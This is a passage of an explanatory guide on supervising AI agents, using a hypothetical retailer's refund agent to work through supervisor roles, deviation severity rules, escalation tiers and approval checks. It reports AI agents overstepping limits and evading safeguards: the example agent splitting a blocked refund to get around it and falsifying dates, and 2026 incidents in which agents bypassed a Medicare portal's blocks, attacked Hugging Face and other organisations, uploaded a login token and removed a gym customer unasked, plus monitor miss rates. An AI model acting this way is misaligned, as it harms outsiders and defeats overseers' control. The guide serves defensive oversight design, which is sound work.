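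| Fitting intentions | Her targets include wrong refunds as well as speed | His bonus depends on keeping the queue short |

The register could list the analyst in place of Brandt, but the analyst fails all four conditions. A candidate can also fail just one. For example, an engineer who didn't know the refund policy would fail the epistemic access condition.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for powers that a supervisor has in name only, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Jarmak found a similar fault in her own approval queue, where missing components let scripts skip the step where they should have waited for a person.

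If the retailer judged Brandt only on how quickly customers get their money, pausing the agent would count against her. Sterz and colleagues warn of similar role conflicts, such as that of an HR manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct the unfairness of the software that ranks them. A supervisor may also stop overruling a system if she must file a report when she overrules it but not when she agrees with it. The retailer could ask for the same short explanation either way.

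*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* deliberately doesn't specify how much power is "sufficient" or which intentions are "fitting", because different systems need different levels of oversight. Jarmak points out that the framework hasn't been empirically validated as a universal test. The conditions can rule out the analyst, but they can't show how many bad refunds Brandt would catch.

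An interview also cannot guarantee good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating and satisfying job may encourage them, which is a reason to give Brandt some say in how she reviews cases and to tell her what happened after she reported a fault.

### One person or several

Several people can share responsibility if each meets the conditions, although each may assume another is watching. A team can cover absences and check cases, but one person should be accountable for whether the arrangement works. The retailer therefore lets several people pause the agent and names Brandt as supervisor.

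Whether a business lead or an engineer should supervise an agent depends on the process. A business lead is better suited to supervise refunds because most of the judgments concern customers and policy, though an engineer should be the technical owner. For an agent that restarts servers, an engineering manager probably runs the process and should supervise it. A company could also create a dedicated job. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* reports on a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends such roles. A full-time supervisor would have more time than Brandt, but would need similar authority over refunds.

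Every agent needs its own register entry, but not necessarily its own supervisor. Suppose the retailer splits the refund agent into one agent that reads the claim, another that applies the policy and a third that pays. If each had a separate supervisor, all three supervisors could find their own agent's work reasonable, leaving nobody responsible for a wrong refund. Assigning one supervisor to the whole process avoids this.

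Grouping agents by process also reduces the number of supervisors a company needs. Simform cites Microsoft's figure of nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365, its agent-management product, across tens of thousands of companies. That is an average of at least 400 per company, and few companies could find 400 suitable supervisors. The number of cases one person can review still limits how far agents can be grouped. If an agent serves two processes with different managers, the simplest solution is often to split it so that each manager can stop their own part.

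### Blame without control

Naming a supervisor can harm the person who takes the job. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it.

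After a $900 mistake, an investigator would find the junior analyst's name in the register and might conclude that supervision had failed, although the analyst could neither see the payment nor stop the agent. Jarmak observes that organisations often assign responsibility to whoever approved an action, monitored the system or happened to be on call.

Such a supervisor may also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had a choice. If the same is true of people who supervise agents, a company that appoints the analyst will have someone to blame, but the analyst will be less likely to feel that the outcome depends on them.

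The reply to Elish's objection is that people must have authority before they are held accountable. Jarmak sees two coherent remedies when someone is responsible for more than they control. The organisation can give them the missing authority, access, tools and time, or it can move the responsibility to someone who already has them. She acknowledges that there is little research on accountability for agents, so the case for this rule rests mainly on its logic. The retailer should let candidates refuse the job until they have passed the stop test.

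Brandt can pause the agent, but she isn't responsible for everything it does. She couldn't have prevented the sofa payment because she didn't know the goodwill function was open. She is responsible for how quickly she confirmed the problem and passed it on, and Whitlock is responsible for the gap in the gate. The register entry separates these duties before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet has a reason to shift the blame.

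The entry also has to stay accurate. Jarmak recommends repeating the check whenever permissions or recovery mechanisms change. If an engineer moved the pause button to a console that Brandt couldn't open, she would still be the named supervisor but could no longer stop the agent.

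## Sorting deviations into minor and major

Under the register entry, Helen Brandt settles minor deviations and passes major ones to Paul Danso, the head of customer operations. This works only if Brandt, her deputy and the monitor would all label each case the same way. Terms such as "costly" and "hard to reverse" are too open to interpretation, so the retailer needs a rule with limits that software can check and people can look up.

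### Risk classes for actions

Companies often start by sorting the actions an agent can take, before it has done anything wrong. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends three tiers based on impact and reversibility:

- autonomous: low-risk, reversible actions that the agent takes alone
- notify: medium-risk actions that go ahead while an operator is aware of them
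- approve: high-risk or irreversible actions that wait for a person's permission

The refund agent's limits already determine which refunds it can issue on its own and which need approval. Refusals might belong in the notify tier, since a wrong refusal costs the customer money but staff can reverse it.

Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, also varies how long an approval lasts. According to IMDA's case study, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. If a later command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can require new approval even if the user has already allowed similar commands. But CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules* documentation says that "allow" rules from trusted sources can bypass the command safety check, so a company relying on that check should test it with its own settings.

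CodeBuddy also splits a compound command into parts, and runs the command without asking only if the rules allow every part. The refund agent needs a similar rule, so that if one request both pays a refund and changes the customer's bank details, the stricter of the two classes applies to the whole request.

Dayos, the automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority within one class of actions at a time, based only on evidence from that class, so a good record on small refunds would not justify letting the agent change bank details.

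An action's class doesn't determine how serious a deviation is. The $45 kettle refund needed approval because it was late, but paying it without approval was only a minor deviation. The agent can issue a $30 refund within the time limit without approval, but if it emails the wrong customer a confirmation containing someone else's address, the deviation is major. A company that reused its action tiers as severity levels would misclassify both deviations.

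### Making the policy precise

The retailer's policy allows refunds of "up to $200 within 30 days of purchase". Before anyone can sort deviations from it, the retailer has to decide whether exactly $200 is allowed, when the 30 days start, and whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole order. If it applies to each payment, the agent could refund a $900 sofa in five payments of $180 without breaking the policy.

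Small differences between a policy's wording and its code also matter. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the accompanying code allows only amounts below $500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends stating who may do what and under which conditions, and replacing words such as "reasonable" with numbers. It warns against conditions of the form "A or B and C". For example, "refund if the item is faulty or late and the customer has returned it" leaves it unclear whether a customer with a faulty item must send it back.

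The software must also have access to the facts the rule depends on. In AWS's policy system, an ordinary rule can use only the input to the current request. If the refund function receives just an order number and an amount, the rule can't check the purchase date. If the agent supplies the date, it can pass on its own mistake, such as using the kettle's delivery date instead of its purchase date.

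One remedy is to take the date directly from the order system. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes another, a rule that compares a request with earlier events in the same session. The example rule allows a transfer only to an account that the agent has already looked up. The retailer could similarly require the date in a refund request to match the one returned by an order lookup.

### Criteria for a major deviation

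The retailer could treat a deviation as major if it meets any of seven criteria, and as minor otherwise. A points system would be less safe because a deviation that leaked an address could still be rated minor if little money was involved.

IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The retailer's rule should classify deviations by the function the agent used, and any deviation that used the irreversible goodwill function should be major. If the classification depended on when someone read the alert, the kettle refund would be minor if they read it in the afternoon but major if they read it after the overnight transfer.

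Under the policy's existing limit, an unapproved payment of more than $200 is major. A smaller one is minor unless it meets another criterion for a major deviation. The limit applies only to money that has left the agent's control, so an attempt that the approval gate blocks doesn't count.

A leak of personal data may cost the retailer nothing at first, so it needs its own criterion. Any message that gives one customer's details to somebody else is major, because the retailer can't undo the disclosure. If the agent only opens more records than it needed, the deviation is minor. Oversharing is a realistic risk. When Google and Singaporean government agencies tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it often included irrelevant personal details. IMDA reports that the agent sometimes treated those details as relevant or treated all the information it had as required.

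Effects on outsiders include harm from payments that the agent wrongly refuses. A monitor that checks only the payments the agent makes would never flag these refusals. A wrong refusal is minor if staff can fix it the same day, and major if the customer suffers an irreparable loss.

An agent may also use access that nobody meant to give it, without causing visible damage. Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour includes uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and attempting to change a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to the model taking initiative in ways the user didn't intend. Brandt's register entry lists what the refund agent may use, and using anything else is a major deviation even if the software permits it. A single blocked attempt is minor, but the deviation becomes major if the agent tries again.

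Concealment is a major deviation regardless of the amount of money involved, because people rely on the agent's records to judge everything else. The rule can be based on observable signs, such as a false purchase date that makes a late refund look timely, or a refused payment that the agent splits into smaller ones. It shouldn't require proof of intent, because neither Brandt nor the monitor can establish it.

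OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. IT Brief UK reports that no real conversation reached this level in five months of monitoring, across tens of millions of internal coding runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them in deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this doesn't show how many deviations both missed, because employees would also be unlikely to notice a well-concealed one.

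The remaining criterion, repetition, applies to groups of deviations. European financial regulation uses a broadly similar list for IT failures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds at which a financial firm must treat an incident as major. Its criteria include the clients affected, data losses, duration and economic impact, according to Cyber Compliance Watch. A bank would have to apply the regulation alongside its own rule for agents, but the retailer can choose its own limits.

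### The refund agent's cases

The following table applies the criteria to eight cases. The action classes are AWS's tiers.

| Case | Action class | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $45 for a kettle after 36 days | Approve | Minor | Small sum that staff can cancel until the overnight transfer |
| Pays $900 for a sofa through the goodwill function | Approve | Major | Over $200, irreversible, and through a function the agent should not have had |
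| Tries to refund $350 without asking, and the gate blocks it | Approve | Minor | No money moved and this was the first attempt |
| Then pays the same $350 as two refunds of $175 | Approve, because the order total is over $200 | Major | Gets around a refusal |
| Sends a refund confirmation containing another customer's address | Autonomous | Major | Personal data reached an outsider |
| Refuses a valid $60 refund, and staff pay it the same day | Notify | Minor | Staff repaired the customer's loss |
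| Quotes another customer's order number, without a name, in an email | Autonomous | Major until a person decides | Unclear whether the number identifies anyone |
| Pays the 20th late refund of $40 in 24 hours | Approve | Major | Reaches the limit for repeated deviations |

### When minor deviations add up

One late refund of $40 is minor, but 100 a day would cost $4,000. If Brandt judged each one separately, she could correctly call them all minor and never tell Danso about the loss. Under a financial regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, recurring incidents may together constitute a major one.

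The retailer could treat a group of deviations as major when the same kind occurs 20 times in 24 hours, or when its cost reaches $1,000 in 24 hours or $4,000 in seven days. At a steady rate of 100 late refunds a day, each for $40, the 20th would come after just under five hours, when the total was $800. Larger refunds could reach the daily cost limit before the 20th deviation, since six late refunds of $180 total $1,080. The weekly limit is for slower losses. Fifteen late refunds of $40 each day would stay below both daily limits and cost $18,000 over 30 days, but they would reach the weekly limit on the seventh day.

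These limits should apply to each kind of deviation separately. The agent makes about 100 minor deviations a day across all kinds, so a combined limit of 20 would count every day as a major incident. The right limit also depends on the normal rate. If late refunds average 10 a day and occur independently, they will reach 20 by chance on about one day in 290. If they average 15, that will happen on about one day in eight, and the retailer should fix the cause or reconsider the limit.

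AWS's rules can add up payments and block any beyond a set total, but only within a single session. If each customer's conversation is a separate session, 100 late refunds to 100 customers would appear as 100 totals of $40. AWS also warns that a caller who controls the session identifier can reset a count by starting a new session. The retailer should therefore calculate its totals from the payment records across all conversations.

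### Fixed rules, models and unclear cases

A fixed rule gives the same answer each time, and Brandt can check why. It works well for sums, dates and lists of permitted functions. But it can't detect that a customer's photo shows a working zip, or that a harmless-looking email reveals someone's illness. IMDA favours fixed controls for higher-risk actions, and suggests using a model where the risk is hard to define in advance, as with harmful content.

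A model can read the photo and the email, but it will miss some cases. Claude Code's auto mode uses models to decide whether to allow an action. The technology blog gu-log (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own evaluation, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and adding a second stage cut this to 0.4%. However, in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

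These figures come from programming and measure whether a model blocks an action, so they can't be used to predict how well a model would sort refund deviations. If the full system's rates did carry over, each day it would miss nearly one of the retailer's five major deviations and wrongly flag about 40 acceptable decisions. Reducing false alarms can therefore do more harm than good if it means missing more major deviations.

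The two methods can work together. *Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, describes an agent called CoCo that runs routine actions without asking and has a model check the rest. If the model fails or takes too long, CoCo asks the user for approval. The retailer could apply its fixed criteria first and then have a model read the messages and photos in the remaining cases. The model could raise a case from minor to major, but only a person could lower one. Otherwise, a persuasive customer message might lead the model to downgrade a case that was correctly marked as major.

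When the rule doesn't settle whether a case is minor or major, the retailer should treat it as major until a person decides. This will sometimes interrupt the agent unnecessarily, but an unclear case left as minor could do more harm while it waits. Brandt can later lower the severity, just as the EU's financial rules let firms reclassify a major incident as non-major in later reports. She should give a written reason when she does, and Danso should review a sample of those decisions in case she is under pressure to keep refunds moving. The retailer should add each decision to the rule as an example, so that the next person doesn't have to settle the same question.

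### Signs of poor sorting

A high share of minor deviations isn't suspicious in itself. At the assumed rates, the retailer would record about 3,000 minor and 150 major deviations in 30 days, so about 95% would be minor. If the major count fell to 10, either the agent had improved or people had started labelling serious cases as minor. To find out which, Danso could reread 50 randomly chosen minor cases. If three of them met a criterion for major, that would suggest that about six of each day's 100 minor cases were mislabelled. The estimate is rough, but it would mean that the retailer might be missing more major deviations than it was recording.

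Frequent reclassification can also reveal a problem. Many changes from major to minor may mean that a limit is too strict, or that people are resolving unclear cases as intended. Changes from minor to major are more worrying because the agent probably kept running until the deviation was reclassified. If most of these changes involve the same criterion, the retailer should rewrite it.

To check whether people apply the rule alike, Brandt and her deputy, Luis Ferreira, could each label the same 100 past deviations without seeing the other's answers. Suppose they produced these results, which use the same counts as Jarmak's example of two graders:

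| | Ferreira: minor | Ferreira: major |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt: minor | 85 | 5 |
| Brandt: major | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 cases, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because both call most cases minor. Each uses "minor" 90% of the time and "major" 10%, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far their actual agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

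kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed on 90% of cases overall, but they agreed on only five of the 15 that at least one of them called major, which is a serious problem.

Kappa has limits too. If both people called every case minor, kappa would be undefined despite their complete agreement, because the formula would divide zero by zero. They could also agree and both be wrong. A random sample of 100 deviations would contain only about five major ones, so a single disagreement could change kappa noticeably. Jarmak illustrates an alternative that takes equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective cases, then reweights the results to match normal conditions.

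The ten disagreements are more useful than the score. If most involve emails that quote another customer's order number, Brandt and Ferreira probably disagree about whether that number is personal data. The retailer can settle this by checking whether a stranger could use the number to look up the customer's name or address, and then add the answer to the rule.

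## Building the escalation path

Labelling a deviation achieves little unless the right person hears about it in time. An escalation path specifies who gets each case, how many minutes they have to respond, what they may do, and who is contacted next if they don't answer. It must also specify what the agent does while it waits.

### Three tiers for the refund agent

Software acts first, and within seconds the approval gate can hold a payment and the monitor can pause the agent. Three tiers of people come next. The deadlines below are invented, like the rest of the example. They run from the moment the monitor flags a case, so leaving it unopened doesn't give anyone more time. The overnight transfer to the bank happens at midnight.

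| Tier | Who | Receives | Deadline | Powers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor on duty: Brandt, Ferreira or the duty manager | All deviations | Major: acknowledge within 5 minutes. Minor: settle by 11 p.m. | Pause the agent, cancel ordinary refunds, settle minor deviations | Major: a second person from this tier at minute 5, Danso at minute 10. Minor: the refund misses that night's transfer |
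| 2 | Danso or his stand-in | Major deviations | 15 minutes | Remove functions, order searches, restart the agent | Chief operating officer at minute 25 |
| 3 | Chief operating officer, with legal and security staff | Leaks of personal data, concealment, and major deviations that nobody has answered | 1 hour | Stop all agents, notify outsiders, withdraw the agent | The agent stays paused |

If everyone missed the alert about the $900 sofa payment, the chief operating officer's phone would ring at minute 25. By then about 174 requests would be waiting for human staff.

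Acknowledging an alert should stop only the first clock. If Brandt opens the sofa case and then has to deal with an angry customer, the software should still pass the case to Danso at minute 15. Brandt can also skip a tier. If the agent has emailed customers' addresses to strangers, she should alert Danso and the chief operating officer at the same time.

The second tier needs a rota as much as the first. At the assumed rate of five major deviations a day, about 27 of the 35 each week would fall outside a 40-hour working week, and Danso can't answer them all. If one happened at 2 a.m. and the agent stayed paused until he arrived at 8 a.m., 2,500 requests would be waiting. He could share the duty with other senior managers, or authorise in advance a restricted restart that lets the agent prepare decisions overnight but not make payments or send emails.

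The five daytime pauses also create work for human staff, who would have to handle about 2,080 of the day's 10,000 requests if each pause lasted an hour, or about 520 if each lasted 15 minutes. The retailer therefore has a strong reason to fix the causes of major deviations. It also has a weaker but more dangerous reason to label fewer deviations as major.

### What pauses and what continues

A pause can cover a single action, one customer's task, the whole agent or every agent the company runs. A pause that is too narrow leaves the agent free to cause the same harm another way, and one that is too wide stops useful work over a single unclear case.

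| What pauses | Example | What continues | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The agent requests approval for a $900 refund | Work that doesn't depend on the answer | The approver |
| One task | The gate blocks a $350 refund that the agent tried to pay without asking | Other customers' requests | The supervisor on duty |
| The agent | The agent pays $900 through the goodwill function | Human staff take new requests | Danso |
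| All agents | Several agents can reach the same unprotected payment function | Human staff take over all the agents' work | Chief operating officer |

When the software blocks an action, it should also pause the rest of the task. In the earlier example, the agent responded to the block on a $350 refund by paying the same sum as two refunds of $175. Freezing that customer's case after the first attempt would have prevented the two smaller refunds. Real agents have also persisted after a refusal. In June 2026, an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, refused some information to an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

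Pausing the agent doesn't recall payments it has already issued. If a fault has affected ordinary refunds since 9 a.m., Brandt must also keep those refunds out of the midnight transfer. The pause button should therefore come with a second control that holds every refund issued since a chosen time.

### Escalation as part of the running software

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats escalation as an operation that software carries out while the agent runs. Conventional access controls allow or deny each request. Tallam proposes six ways to interrupt an agent:

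- pause: hold the agent until a condition is met, such as the monitor finishing a check
- escalate: send the decision to someone with more authority and wait for the answer
- narrow: let the agent continue with fewer permissions, as when Danso restarts it without the goodwill function
- modify: change the action before it happens, for example by removing another customer's address from an email
- defer: wait for a particular fact, such as the warehouse confirming a return, and reconsider if it hasn't arrived by a deadline
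- rollback: take the agent back to an earlier point and reverse what it has done since, where possible

Danso can answer an escalation with any of the six, and so doesn't have to choose between restarting the agent unchanged and leaving it off. This makes a 15-minute pause more realistic.

Tallam also identifies seven points in an agent's work where software can step in, from forming a plan to completing the record. The critical point is when an action takes effect outside the system. Until then, blocking the action is enough, but afterwards someone has to compensate for it. Goodwill payments take effect at once, so any check on them has to happen before they are made.

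In Tallam's own tests, the core of the design made each decision in a few millionths of a second. Software would therefore add almost nothing to the retailer's response time, and nearly all the minutes in the tier table are time for people to respond. Tallam hasn't tested the full system on a live agent, and argues that the list of six interruptions is complete but doesn't formally prove it.

### When a refusal arrives too late

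Suppose the agent asks at 10:00 for permission to refund $350 on a late return. While it waits, it emails the customer that the money is on its way and cancels her replacement order. Brandt refuses the refund at 10:12. The approval gate stopped the payment, but the customer still has a written promise of a refund, and her replacement order has been cancelled.

To prevent this, the software must block every later step that depends on the answer. When the agent asks for approval, the software should:

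1. save the request and the state of the order
2. block payments, messages and order changes for that customer
3. let the agent continue with other customers
4. apply the decision, then unblock only what the decision allows

If the agent has already gone ahead, staff have to undo its steps one at a time. Tallam adopts database engineering's saga pattern, which pairs each step with another that compensates for it. Reinstating the replacement order would compensate for cancelling it, if the item is still in stock. Staff can't unsend the email, so the retailer can only send a correction or honour the promise. Tallam recommends deciding in advance which actions staff can reverse fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for those they can't reverse.

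If the software checks for approval and then pays in a separate step, Brandt's refusal might arrive between the two, so the payment system should check and pay in one indivisible operation. Two people may also answer the same request differently. A cautious rule is to let a refusal override an approval until the money has been sent.

### Refusing an expired approval

An approval applies to the facts the approver saw. Suppose the agent requests a $900 refund for a wardrobe at 10:00 and a manager approves it at 10:05. A minute later, an unrelated major deviation pauses the agent before it pays. The customer phones, and an employee refunds her by hand at 11:00. When Danso restarts the agent at 11:30, it still has an approval for $900 and could pay her again.

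The payment system should therefore treat each approval as a single-use permit. It should release the money only if all of these are true:

- the approval is less than 30 minutes old and the agent hasn't used it before
- the amount, customer and payment function match those in the request
- the order hasn't changed since the manager approved the refund
- nobody has paused the agent since then

The wardrobe approval fails three of these checks. The request should then go back to the queue as a new one, with a note about the manual refund, so that the manager doesn't approve it again from memory.

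Payment systems also commonly use an identifier that stops the same instruction from running twice, and Tallam lists one among the details to store before an action takes effect. The identifier would stop the agent from sending its own $900 payment twice. The check on the order is still necessary because the refund that staff paid by hand has a different identifier, so the agent could still duplicate it.

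### When the deadline passes

If nobody answers a request for approval, the software can either keep holding the action or let it proceed. In some software, the definition of a pause determines which happens. In Tallam's scheme, a pause with a time limit ends when the limit expires, and the agent resumes, so an agent held just before a payment could make the payment without an answer. With Tallam's "defer", the software evaluates the action again at the deadline and may escalate the case. Two products that both offer "approval with a timeout" could therefore handle the same $900 request in opposite ways.

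A simple calculation can compare the cost of letting unanswered requests proceed with the cost of holding them overnight. Let *p* be the share of these requests that a manager would have refused, *L* the loss from paying one of those, and *D* the cost of keeping a valid customer waiting overnight. Letting a request proceed costs *pL* on average, and holding it costs (1 − *p*)*D*. If *p* is 5% and *D* is $10, letting a $900 refund proceed costs $45 on average and holding it costs $9.50. For a late refund of $40, proceeding costs $2 and holding still costs $9.50, so proceeding looks cheaper.

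This calculation assumes that *p* stays at 5%, but it may not. If unanswered requests go through, dishonest customers can learn to make their claims at 3 a.m. An agent that sends too many requests for people to read would also get more of them through. The retailer should therefore hold all payments that need approval, including small ones. IMDA likewise advises refusing the action by default when the approval process fails.

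Other agents may need to act without approval when no supervisor answers. For example, if an agent detects a bank card that looks stolen and nobody answers at night, waiting could let a thief keep using the card, while an unnecessary freeze is easy to lift. The company should list such exceptions in the policy beforehand and limit them to reversible actions where delay does more harm than a mistake.

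AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely when approval has no time limit, and recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. It also advises monitoring the length of the queue. For the refund agent, a held request should stay open overnight and go to the top of the morning queue, and the customer should get a message saying when to expect an answer. An expired deadline shouldn't count as a refusal, because refusing a valid refund is itself a deviation.

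### What an escalation message should contain

If a message reads only "High risk: 0.87", Brandt has to find out for herself what happened. AWS recommends that a request for review include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and a history of the agent's actions. The reviewer also needs a question they can answer in one line, the available options, and the reason the software can't decide by itself. The message should state what has stopped and what would restart it.

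The alert for the sofa payment might look like this.

| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Alert | Major deviation: refund agent paused at 11:42 |
| Question | Did anyone authorise the $900 payment on order 58213? |
| What happened | At 11:41 the agent paid $900 for a damaged sofa through the goodwill function, without approval |
| At stake | $900 that staff cannot cancel, and possibly earlier payments by the same route |
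| Evidence | Payment record, customer's message and photos, agent's last 20 actions |
| Agent's explanation | Customer reported damage, so a goodwill payment was appropriate |
| Options | Pass to Paul Danso, or record who authorised it and lower the severity |
| Recommendation | Pass to Paul Danso |
| Why you | A manager may have agreed to the payment by phone |
| Paused | The whole agent; staff are taking new requests |
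| Who can restart it | Paul Danso |
| Reply by | 11:47, then Luis Ferreira; 11:52, then Paul Danso |

The facts in the message should come from the payment and order systems. The agent's explanation is useful, but it belongs on a separate line because the agent may have misunderstood the policy or be covering up a mistake. If the sofa message had relied on the agent's explanation, it might have described an authorised goodwill payment.

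The recommendation can save Brandt time, but it can also influence her. This matters little in the sofa case, because the evidence is clear and passing the case on is the cautious choice. In an unclear case, the software could hide its recommendation until she has recorded her own view.

Brandt's phone should ring only for major deviations. Minor ones go into a queue that she works through, because she would learn to ignore messages of this kind if she received a hundred a day.

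### AI reviewers before the human

Software can review some cases before they reach Brandt. AWS suggests an automated first check that filters out clear policy violations, so that people see only ambiguous cases. The retailer should still record and count the violations the filter blocks. Otherwise the agent could try the same forbidden payment 50 times, and no one would know that a minor deviation had become a major one.

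Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, tested a more elaborate arrangement for medical questions. They placed AI reviewers in up to three tiers, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each reviewer rates the risk, gives a confidence score, explains its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate. One recommendation to escalate is enough to send the case up, but reviewers in the next tier can send it back.

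The system outperformed the other methods tested on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it matched the target decision in 62.0% of medical triage cases, against 57.1% for the best alternatives. It responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, against 60.6% for the next-best method, though the reported margins of error overlap. It still failed more than a third of the cases in each test.

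Kim and colleagues found that putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, and better than saving them for the last tier. Removing the first tier also did the most damage, but that comparison is unclear because it removed three reviewers, while removing the third tier removed only one. They are also inconsistent about the benchmark they used for this comparison, since they define a lower score as safer but treat higher scores as better in their results.

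Still, a weak first reviewer is likely to do damage, because a case it wrongly clears never reaches the stronger ones. If the retailer's reviewer sees only the 105 deviations a day that the monitor would ideally flag, the retailer should be able to afford the better model for all of them, rather than using a cheap model first and an expensive one for the few cases that remain.

Unexpectedly, the reviewers' confidence was also often high when they requested a human, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. A rule that called a person only when confidence was low would have missed those cases. The retailer should therefore escalate according to the stakes, even when the reviewing model's confidence is high.

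AI reviewers can fail together. When Kim and colleagues told some of them to play down risks and resist escalation, safety fell as the number of these reviewers grew, though it fell less than in two other multi-agent systems. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. All of this evidence comes from healthcare benchmarks and 2025 models, and none of it from agents acting on real systems. It supports using AI reviewers to gather evidence, raise a case's severity and escalate it, but not letting them close a major case or restart the agent.

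### Late escalation in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how much time can pass between an agent's action and a warning to the people affected. Most involved internal or test agents running without the safeguards on public products, so they don't show how often deployed agents act this way. The delays came mainly from how people searched for incidents and passed on what they found, and similar delays could happen with any agent.

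The dates in the following table come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's account of its own tests, and government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* dates the earliest Anthropic cases to April. The evidence on Google is weaker and comes from a short Ukrainian-language news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

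| Incident | Agent's action | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare statistics portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI test agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic test agents and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
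| Google test agent and three companies | May | No date given | No date given |

Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it discovered the incidents, with at least 85 days passing between the earliest case and its identification. The company found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and sent notices four days later. A faster escalation path would therefore have saved only a few days, while an earlier review could have saved months. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

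In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August but waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency in charge. Its email went to an inbox for public tip-offs and sat unread for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. The harm seems to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records. But a more serious warning sent to the same inbox could have gone unread for just as long.

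Before the Hugging Face attack, alerts reached people who didn't act strongly enough. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by test agents inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made changes, then resumed such tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood how significant the earlier activity was, which included agents exchanging messages in a way nobody intended.

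The June alert was less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight, because responders were judging unusual behaviour in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI acknowledges only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Even so, a written rule could have taken the decision away from whoever was on call. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, and who may pause activity, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The retailer's tiers define the same things, so a duty manager who thinks a $900 payment is probably harmless still has to pass it to Danso.

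Stopping the agents also took time. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began shutting down the test runs about five and a half hours after the first alert, and agents gained further access in the meantime. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the models involved was shut down, but they found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July. A company that might need to stop all its agents therefore needs a complete list of them, and should practise using it to shut them down.

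OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and announced the incident publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). But Hugging Face had already found the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after a Reuters story in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

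The retailer should therefore assign the job of telling outsiders in advance. Once Danso confirms that a deviation has harmed someone outside the company, legal staff might have 24 hours to tell whoever was harmed, or less if the law sets a shorter deadline. They should write to an address where a person is known to reply, ask for a reply, and phone if none comes.

Agents in ordinary use can harm people who have no way of finding out for themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and couldn't undo the removal. That customer would probably assume the class was still full unless the gym or the user told them otherwise.

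## Keeping supervisors attentive and their workload manageable

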